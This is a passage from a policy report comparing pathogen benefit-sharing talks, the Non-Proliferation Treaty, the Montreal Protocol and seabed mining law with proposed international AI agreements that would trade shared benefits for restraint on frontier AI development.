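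According to Buder, the EU and other industrialised countries object on practical grounds that applying full obligations from the earliest research would burden university laboratories and small biotechnology firms as heavily as large manufacturers, years before anyone had a product to share. Some would get their material elsewhere and leave the system altogether. Experience with the Nagoya Protocol supports this concern, since its permits are hardest on researchers with no profits. But the concern does not count against a contract whose obligations begin only when a company sells something, as they do for vaccine makers under the influenza framework.

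The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the demand for contracts up front a "transactional approach" that is "very unsuited to get to good results" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia's delegate, speaking in September for a group of 33 mostly developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

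The developing countries have won part of this argument. When the Assembly extended the talks in May, it instructed the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". The negotiators have yet to agree whether the annex will contain the full contracts or only minimum terms. A German participant quoted in Global Health Hub Germany's *Global Health at a Crossroads* suggested leaving the exact wording until after the annex is adopted. That might well produce a text by May, but developing countries would then have accepted a duty to share before they knew what they would get in return, much as they did with the crops in the Plant Treaty.

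Governments also disagree about whether companies' payments should cover only the cost of running the system, as with flu, or rise with the commercial value of the products, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*.

### How much leverage does a virus give?

The African model depends on manufacturers needing something they can get only by signing. James Love, KEI's director, doubts that they will need to sign. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), a note to negotiators, he points out that the virus behind COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find. The proposed system would not be exclusive, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside it. A company that can get samples elsewhere has little reason to promise a fifth of its output.

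COVID-19 supports Love's argument more strongly than he suggests. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from it within days. If China had demanded a contract first, it would have had perhaps a few weeks to negotiate before the virus appeared in other countries' hospitals.

Scientists can also weaken a government's position without meaning to. During the recent hantavirus outbreak, researchers based in Switzerland were among the first to sequence the virus, and they released the data for anyone to use. Ugandan and Congolese researchers put their Ebola sequences on the same platform but restricted how others could use them. If the Swiss group had sequenced the Ebola samples and released the data as openly, the restriction might have had very little effect.

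The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and has since made its own agreements with individual countries, which would share samples and data with the US government in exchange for health aid. It had signed nearly three dozen of these agreements by late April 2026. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, has compiled the sample-sharing clauses from those that African governments have published. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in the Health Policy Watch series, compares the deals to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. An African government that has promised its samples to the United States will find it harder to insist that everyone else sign a contract with WHO first.

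When Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples in 2007, its strains were circulating mainly within the country, few people outside Asia had caught the virus, and WHO's laboratories needed a steady supply of new samples because the virus kept changing. Withholding seems to work best when a pathogen is confined to one place, users need samples repeatedly, and the outbreak has not yet become a pandemic. Flu meets those conditions unusually often, so KEI has reason to complain that the negotiators are relying too heavily on the influenza framework as a model.

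### Enforcing at the point of sale

Love would attach the obligation to the sale of the product. Under his draft text, every country that joined the agreement would require manufacturers to show a binding contract with WHO before registering or selling a pandemic product there. The rule would apply even if the company had never used a sample or sequence from the system. It would cover only the product's use against the pathogen in question, so a company could keep selling the same drug for other diseases without a contract.

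This would remove the need to prove where a product came from. Love thinks such proof is becoming impossible anyway, because companies increasingly design vaccines and drugs with AI models trained on millions of sequences, and nobody can show that a particular sequence led to the result. It would also let scientists share data freely in the first weeks of an outbreak, when speed matters most. Companies have no substitute for the European market, whereas they can usually get a virus from another source.

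The rule's strength would depend on which governments applied it. If 50 low-income countries adopted it and the large markets did not, a manufacturer could ignore them and lose few sales. Enforcement power would shift from the countries where outbreaks start to the countries that buy the most medicine. The EU, the largest market in the talks, opposes compulsory contracts. Love acknowledges that governments could disregard the obligations, as some did during COVID-19, citing national security. He expects the rule to work once enough countries apply it and the donors that buy vaccines for poor countries also insist on it.

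Love's note also does not address the problem of timing. A company applies for approval when it has a working vaccine and people are dying. A health minister who refused to register the vaccine because the company had no contract with WHO would be keeping it from the country's own citizens, and the company would know that the minister was unlikely to hold out for long. Governments could avoid this by requiring the contract in advance, for instance as a condition of selling ordinary vaccines, but Love's draft deliberately excludes ordinary products.

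The access contract has the advantage because companies sign it before the emergency, when the promise requires little of them, and it is already in force when the vaccine arrives. Companies signed all the flu contracts this way.

### Why developing countries want to keep the link

They insist on the link between samples and benefits mainly because it is the only leverage they control themselves. Enforcement at the point of sale would make them depend again on rich countries' governments to police their own companies, which those governments have made little effort to do under the Nagoya Protocol. Pakistan, speaking for the countries of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, told the September meeting that "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" could not replace the link.

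They also want to know who is using the data. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, WHO would have to find thousands of unknown users afterward and persuade them to sign. Requiring users to register doesn't have to make the data secret. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan note that Germany itself has described GISAID as open access, though this widely used flu and COVID-19 database requires registration.

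Strobeyko, in *When science meets sovereignty*, proposes a division that would address part of each side's case. Physical samples would keep their binding contracts, because a laboratory can withhold a vial. Sequence data would be shared freely, and users would take on obligations later, when they published, patented or sold something. Love's proposal is compatible with this, since it keeps access contracts but stops WHO from depending on them alone. Combining the two looks better than using either alone, because the contracts would bind the large manufacturers in advance and the sales rule would cover companies that got their virus elsewhere.

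Developing countries may gain most by withholding the promise to share samples, which is worth more than any single sample. Some governments, mostly in developed countries, want every country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen and to supply it on request. Only the country that first identifies a virus can provide that early warning, because other sources appear only after the virus has spread. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, that without access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. The buy-in that an AI agreement would need is more like this promise than like a plant or a virus.

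The American deals weaken this position because each government that signs one has separately traded away its promise to share samples. They also suggest that the promise has value, since the United States is willing to give health aid in return.

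## Have shared benefits ever bought restraint?

Unlike the genetic-resource agreements, three other agreements limited what countries could build or extract: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the law of the deep seabed. The Montreal Protocol offers the strongest evidence that payments changed behaviour, although trade limits and cheap substitutes caused much of the change. Nuclear assistance probably didn't lead to much restraint, and restraint on seabed mining lasted mainly because mining was unprofitable.

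### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

The treaty took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In return, those members got two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

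The technology was a weak inducement to join the treaty, because outsiders could get it too. The IAEA was founded in 1957 to help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and it aids its members whether or not they have joined the treaty. By the 1960s, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), the agency's dominant states were talking about safeguards as much as assistance, and other members had realised that the help came with conditions. But the conditions covered particular reactors and materials, so a country could accept them and still keep the option of building a bomb elsewhere.

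In 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, as Fuhrmann notes in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asks for safeguards on what its members sell.

In 1978 the United States went further and made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear sites. The suppliers' group didn't adopt the same rule until 1992, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017). So for the treaty's first 22 years, a country could stay out of it and still hope to buy reactors from some supplier.

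The penalty was also negotiable. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the 1992 rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. India can now import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. Few countries could expect the same treatment, but a large country deciding whether to stay out of an AI agreement would probably notice the precedent.

### Did nuclear assistance prevent weapons programmes or help them?

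*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. If sharing the technology had encouraged restraint, they should have been less likely to do so. The data covered more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, made weapons more likely.

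The United States, for example, supplied Iran with a research reactor when the two countries were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists used fuel pellets from that reactor in secret experiments on separating plutonium.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid, which is closer to what Article IV promises. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (making and reusing reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Much of the agency's aid goes to medicine, farming and other uses, so this finding counts only against fuel-cycle help.

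Miller doubts that nuclear power leads to weapons. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme.

| What counts as a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme with one | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

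The result depends on the definition because weapons programmes are so rare. The percentages imply about 15 programme starts, only one of them in a country with a working power reactor. That country was Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb. One more such case would have doubled the 0.17% and reversed the comparison in the top row.

The higher figure in the bottom row also shrinks once wealth and industry are accounted for, since countries that can build power stations can more easily build weapons. The odds are then 40% higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

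Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than 20 countries in that data set signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Some governments may also have sought agreements because they were already interested in nuclear weapons, which would make nuclear assistance look more dangerous than it was.

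Suppliers also keep more leverage when they provide power stations than when they provide training. They cannot take back the skills they teach, but a power station needs fuel every few years. When Miller was writing, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group, so a customer that started a weapons programme risked losing part of its electricity. A public energy programme also gives foreign intelligence agencies sites and purchases to watch. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues from the history of Yugoslavia that civil cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' ability to build weapons.

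None of this research gives much reason to think that assistance led to restraint. At best, it gave suppliers leverage over countries that had come to depend on them. The form of the benefit probably mattered more than its value, since a supplier can stop supplying fuel but can't take back the training it has given physicists.

Many countries did refrain from building nuclear weapons, however. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has left the treaty and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. Defenders of the treaty attribute this partly to inspections, which reduce uncertainty about what other members are doing. A government that wants a bomb only if its neighbour builds one gains from that assurance even if it receives no technology.

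It is hard to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Thirteen quantitative studies have reached different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty, so comparing members with non-members can overstate its effect. Pressure also played a part. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on the technology.

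### Two direct trades

Two deals outside the treaty text traded nuclear benefits for restraint more explicitly. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States and its partners would provide two power reactors and, until they were running, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted about eight years. The partners had aimed to finish the first reactor by 2003 but only began its main construction in 2002. That same year, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

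That deal produced a substantial delay. It failed as a permanent settlement because each side could say the other had not kept its promises, and because the freeze on plutonium production left another way to build a bomb.

The United Arab Emirates made a less demanding trade in 2009. It agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in exchange for nuclear cooperation with the United States, and now runs four South Korean-built reactors. Fuhrmann recommends attaching this condition to nuclear aid generally. The Emirates had no enrichment plants to close, though, so they gave up little. The deal also lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better one.

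### The unpaid half of the nuclear bargain

Article VI also called for restraint by the five nuclear powers, but set no timetable. Non-nuclear members had some leverage because the treaty ran for only 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers made political commitments to a nuclear test ban and to working towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

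Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later and it has never taken effect. The Middle East zone has never been created. The nuclear powers did reduce the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 by 2025, but the United States and Russia made most of those cuts through deals with each other as the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

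In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. No nuclear-armed country has joined it. The countries that voted for the ban have still stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their grievance has not so far led them to build nuclear weapons.

It has made cooperation harder. NPT members hold a review conference roughly every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a sentence in the draft that said Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites. Many other governments wanted the text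 to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, compares this with the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, each of which was also over a single regional issue. In 2015, though, that issue was part of the treaty bargain itself. The United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which non-nuclear members had been promised as part of the deal to extend the treaty in 1995. Twenty years later, they were still trying to get what they had been promised, and they could no longer use the treaty's expiry date as leverage.

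*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses that continued after the 2026 conference. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but a failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. The attacks on Iran may do more harm, because a government that accepts inspections expects them to lower its risk of attack. However, Iran's own violations make its case a poor guide to how others would treat a fully compliant member.

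### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and to clean electronics. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could wait ten years before making the cuts.

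The grace period was not enough to persuade China and India to join. They used only a small share of the world's CFCs, but they had more than a third of its people, many of whom would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. If both countries stayed out, their growing use of CFCs could eventually cancel the cuts made elsewhere. They saw little reason to join, since industrial countries had caused nearly all the damage and foreign companies owned the replacement technology.

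In London in 1990, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol from a 50% cut in CFCs to a phase-out and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying. They set the fund's budget at $160 million for the first three years and agreed to raise it to as much as $240 million if more countries joined, with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

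The fund pays the extra cost of complying. If an Indian refrigerator factory must spend $1.2 million on new equipment and training to stop using CFCs, and will save $200,000 because the new equipment is more efficient, it can apply for the $1 million difference. The grant leaves the factory no worse off, and the donors know what change their money is paying for.

A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund, so neither group can control it alone. Donor governments contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, so the money doesn't depend on a company making a profit. By about 2020 the committee had approved roughly $4 billion for more than 8,000 projects, and governments later agreed on $965 million for 2024–26. The fund has averaged well over $100 million a year, compared with the $6.2 million a year that governments report from genetic-resource contracts.

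Developing countries had phased out almost all CFCs by 2010, as the Protocol required. Some producers later cheated. Scientists measuring the air found new emissions of one banned CFC from about 2013 and traced a large share of them to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after researchers published their findings and Chinese authorities tightened enforcement. AI development leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would need other ways to detect violations.

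### Why payments and trade limits worked together

The Protocol also penalizes countries for staying out. Its members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they agreed to stop importing products from non-members that contained the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that payments and trade limits succeeded in combination.

For a country that exports refrigerators, staying out costs more as more of its customers join, because it can go on selling only to those that haven't. The threat of trade limits also becomes more credible as membership grows. Without the limits, factories could move to non-members and export from there, which would undo the members' cuts and take away jobs, so members have their own reasons to carry out the threat. The Protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption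 had joined, so the limits applied to a large market from the beginning.

Trade limits were weaker against China and India, which could make CFC products for their own huge markets. The limits were also hard to justify on their own, because they would have punished poor countries for refusing to pay for damage that rich countries had done. The fund addressed both problems, but money without trade limits would have let a country hold out for a better offer while attracting the factories that members were closing.

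Nearly every country faced the payments and the trade limits together, so their effects are hard to separate. The timing suggests the money was decisive for China and India, since the 1987 text already contained the trade limits and the grace period, but neither country joined until the fund existed. For a smaller country that depended on exports, the trade limits may well have been enough.

Both worked as well as they did because CFCs were fairly easy to replace. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Electronics companies found new cleaning methods, some of them cheaper than the old ones. Consumers kept their refrigerators and hardly noticed the change.

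Restraint was therefore well worth the cost for the rich countries. The US government estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On the same estimates, the benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if the country had made the cuts alone. It would have held back without being paid, but it needed other countries to join so that their growing use of CFCs did not erode its gains.

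A limit on AI capabilities would be harder to bear than the limits on CFCs were, because the capability is often what developers sell. Existing models and specialised systems could replace only some of what developers gave up. Frontier states also disagree about how large the danger is, whereas by 1990 there was little serious dispute that CFCs were destroying ozone.

### Seabed mining

The law of the deep seabed is closest to the AI bargain in its design, because it was meant to make countries with the technology hold back from mining and then share the proceeds. Parts of the Pacific floor beyond any country's jurisdiction are covered in potato-sized rocks containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted, over the objections of many industrial states, that nobody should mine them until governments had agreed on an international system. The following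 year the Assembly declared the seabed the "common heritage of mankind".

Governments completed that system in 1982 as part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A new International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the income, giving particular consideration to developing countries. A company that wanted to mine would have to survey an area big enough for two mines and leave half of it for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. It would also have to sell the Enterprise its technology on fair terms. Production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

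Developing countries could offer to recognise mining licences, though they had no ships or mining equipment to withhold. A company that spends a billion dollars or more on a mine wants a legal title that nobody will challenge, and it could get that only if nearly all countries accepted its licence.

The Reagan administration decided that recognition was not worth accepting the Convention's terms. The United States voted against the Convention, and a 1980 law already allowed it to license its own companies to mine. Most other large industrial states also stayed out. By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all of them came from developing countries, which had neither the money nor the technology to mine.

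Governments therefore rewrote the mining terms in July 1994. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and governments' duty to finance the Enterprise. They also gave groups of industrial states the power to block decisions in the Authority's council, and guaranteed the United States a seat there if it joined. Most industrial states then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the Convention. Easier terms for American companies did not win Senate approval for the biodiversity treaty either.

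The developing countries had given up much of what they asked for in return, and they have received nothing even under the reduced deal. By late 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and there was no mining income to share.

Companies mostly held back from seabed mining for commercial reasons, since metal prices fell in the 1980s and mining on land was cheaper. The American company Lockheed held licences under US law from 1984 but never mined under them. When interest in the seabed revived, Lockheed explored through a British subsidiary with contracts from the International Seabed Authority, which suggests that it valued broadly recognised rights even though it had the option of using its US licences.

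The United States is now testing how much restraint shared benefits can secure in deep-sea mining. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under a 1980 US law on seabed mining. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. It had explored there under contracts from the International Seabed Authority, sponsored by the small island states of Nauru and Tonga, in areas that earlier explorers had set aside for developing countries.

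Other companies have followed. Deep Sea Minerals said in June 2026 that its application had cleared an early stage of the American process (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). In September the US interior secretary told G20 energy ministers that permits could come within months (Gleason 2026, *US aims to issue deep-sea mining permits within months*).

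The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued the American agency responsible, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for certifying the exploration application without releasing the relevant documents. *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, describes the complaint. The case concerns American procedure, not the rights of other countries.

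Members of the Convention have a duty not to recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside its system. They could bar their companies from shipping, smelting or buying metal mined under such claims, which would cause problems for a firm whose partners include a Swiss-based ship operator and a Japanese smelter. If they allow the trade, the United States will have lost little by staying out of the Convention.

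### Who held back, and who got paid

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back | Countries without nuclear weapons; the five nuclear powers promised to disarm later | Rich countries first, developing countries after a delay | Countries and companies able to mine |
| Who was to benefit | Countries without nuclear weapons | Developing countries that gave up CFCs | All countries, especially developing ones |
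| What outsiders lost | Little at first; access to most nuclear exports after 1992, with an exception for India | Trade in CFCs and in products containing them | A vote, and a title that other countries recognise |
| Whether the benefit changed behaviour | Doubtful for technology; assurance about neighbours probably mattered more | Yes, most clearly for China and India | No benefit has been paid |

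In the nuclear and ozone agreements, the countries that received help were mainly the ones giving something up. The help compensated them, and donors could cut it off if a country broke its promise. In the AI bargain, frontier states would give up the most and also provide the benefits, while most excluded countries would receive benefits for supporting limits on work they could not do anyway.

Under two of the older agreements, the countries with the technology were supposed to hold back. The nuclear powers promised to disarm in return for other countries joining, and the countries able to mine the seabed were to wait and share the proceeds in return for recognition. After more than half a century, the nuclear powers have still not finished disarming. The United States never accepted the seabed terms, even after other governments rewrote them largely to suit it.

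The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent because its rich members restrained themselves and paid others to follow. They had already concluded that restraint was worth far more to them than it cost. If frontier states reached the same conclusion about AI, a fund for excluded countries would add fairly little to the cost of protecting that restraint.

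## What benefit-for-restraint bargains have been proposed for AI?

Proposals for AI bargains mostly draw on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several follow the treaty in mainly restricting the countries that receive the benefits, which would refrain from building or spreading dangerous AI. Only some would also limit the leading developers.

### Sharing technology with a rival that stops racing

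Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use a mathematical model to study when a technology leader can persuade a rival to drop out of a race. In the model, two states do AI research over many rounds. Each advance brings some profit, but some new technologies harm both states. The first to reach "transformative AI", a milestone that could give its owner extraordinary new powers, wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In every round, the leader can share discoveries with the laggard if the laggard avoids the most dangerous technology.

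Paying the laggard instead works badly. Suppose the laggard is two years behind and agrees to stand still for a yearly payment. After five years it would be seven years behind and unable to catch up, so the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

If the leader shares research, the laggard stays roughly two years behind but can still threaten to re-enter the race if the sharing stops. That threat keeps the leader sharing without an outside enforcer. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can fully observe the other's actions.

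However, a deal requires a gap between the two states that is neither too large nor too small. When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the final prize is large, a laggard that is too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. A laggard that is nearly level with the leader presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

This is bad news for excluded countries, most of which are not in the race and so cannot threaten to resume it. The model fits the United States and China better, or perhaps the next few contenders. In the full version of GovAI's report on benefit-sharing, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025) named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries with companies pursuing frontier capabilities in early 2025. The leader in the model also doesn't promise to slow down, although with less competition it can think longer before it deploys something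 risky.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its main historical case is the nuclear treaty. It credits civilian aid with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, though the statistical studies of nuclear aid give less reason for confidence. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing a particular technology could make a race worse by bringing a laggard close enough to the lead to tempt it to compete when it otherwise would not have.

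Dennis and colleagues also discuss a broader trade that Justen suggested in 2024. Frontier states would promise other countries part of their financial gains and some useful technologies. If the promise were credible, those countries could gain more by cutting back their own AI programmes than by gambling on winning the AI race.

A country with a serious programme might still want more than money. Once it had stopped frontier work, it would depend on the leader's goodwill, so it could reasonably ask for something the leader cannot easily take back, such as a say in how the leader uses its best models. The leader would probably find it much harder to share power in this way than to share benefits.

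### Tying benefits to safety rules

The report by Dennis and colleagues surveys options but does not draft an agreement. It sorts the benefits frontier states could share into three categories: resources for developing AI (computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished models, and money from AI profits or taxes.

Its strategic argument starts from a collective action problem. All countries may gain from common safety rules, but each has a reason to let its own developers ignore them. A country with a small AI industry may also fear that the rules will keep it small. Making benefits conditional on compliance would give such a country a reason to join.

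The report acknowledges that the bargain might not work. AI may spread through ordinary markets anyway, which would make the offer worth little. Frontier states may also not deliver what they promise. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is also when a bargain over restraint would matter most.

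A broken promise could leave a recipient worse off than no promise. For example, a health ministry that had planned its clinics around a foreign AI model would have to reorganize them if the provider withdrew the model.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious schemes. This is sensible as aid, but it leaves frontier states with less to trade for restraint later. On the other hand, a record of keeping small promises would make larger ones easier to believe.

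In a December 2025 framework, Adan and colleagues define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework rests on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what countries outside the rich world need before they can use the benefits.

A rule against spreading dangerous capabilities would stop leading developers from releasing or selling models that have them, but not from training such models and keeping them private. A company that did this would lose some sales but keep its lead, while countries that rely on free downloads would lose access to the model. Non-proliferation can therefore widen the gap that the other two parts of the framework are meant to narrow.

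### Chips as the reward

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also from 2024, is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. It proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home and keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members. Members would also share benefits, partly to make up for the burden of the rules. American developers would have to follow safety rules too, so the leaders would accept more obligations than in the model of the two-state race.

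Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how chips could be used to sustain an agreement. Each government would first regulate the largest training runs on its territory, which regulators at the time defined as those above roughly 10^26 operations. A company would have to notify the government before such a run, and later it might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries applied them, and promote wider access to AI.

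A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give governments an incentive to enforce the standards. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A government that let its developers ignore the standards would lose its supply, quickly hurting its own companies.

Few companies would have to cooperate for this to work. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The scheme has strong leverage as long as frontier models need enormous numbers of new chips. Belfield says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need, and Barnett's estimates suggest that algorithms are quickly reducing it.

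The restraint is also mild, since the leaders would accept supervision and go on building more powerful models. Regulators could refuse a training run that looked too dangerous, but the agency's job would be to promote frontier AI and make it safe. Belfield proposes that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies eventually carry out the largest runs.

An excluded country might also ask whether access to chips is really a benefit. If it can already buy them, the agreement takes that access away and offers it back on conditions. Dennis and colleagues give nearly the same example of coercion, in which a frontier state restricts technology that would have spread through trade, then eases the restrictions for countries that sign. They also worry that monitoring devices built into shared chips could stop recipients from using the chips for their own purposes.

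Belfield could answer that the condition is a safety rule, because unsupervised chips are dangerous wherever they are. That answer is persuasive only if frontier states accept the same inspections in their own data centres. Belfield's scheme would cover those data centres, which makes it easier to defend than today's export controls, under which the exporting country inspects others without being inspected itself.

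### A cap that also binds the leaders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Its limit of 10^24 operations on new training would apply to everyone, including American and Chinese companies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than that, and many are available to download. People could keep using these models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. New runs large enough to need monitoring would require written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

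The agreement's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to non-members. Non-members would also need special authorisation to buy other advanced chips, including any made with 28-nanometre technology or better. If these restrictions were not enough, members could stop non-members from renting AI chips over the internet or using models online.

Even members would need the United States and China to agree to each purchase of machines that make AI chips, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

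These benefits are fairly small. A member would pay the market price for its chips and could use them only for permitted work under supervision. Scher and colleagues mention pooling resources at an early stage, so that countries could benefit from AI without running separate programmes, but they do not develop the idea. They expect most governments to come to fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to join for that reason. A government with this fear would benefit mainly from the limit itself.

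The penalties are much heavier than the rewards. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the member give up its hardware. If any member had credible evidence that a facility was being used to develop superintelligence, it could sabotage or bomb the facility as a last resort, even in a country that had never signed the agreement.

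Scher and colleagues defend the threat of force by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, no country can safely be allowed to opt out. But a government that doubts the danger would see an agreement that offers it the right to buy chips and threatens it with air strikes, which is very different from an exchange of benefits for buy-in.

Excluded countries would also have little control. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Together they could amend the agreement. Other members could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. Either power could block a formal finding against itself, so in practice keeping each within the limit would depend on the other.

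*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same training limits but distributes power differently. Each member would have one vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. The conference would elect ten of the council's 15 members, and the other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most council decisions would need only a majority.

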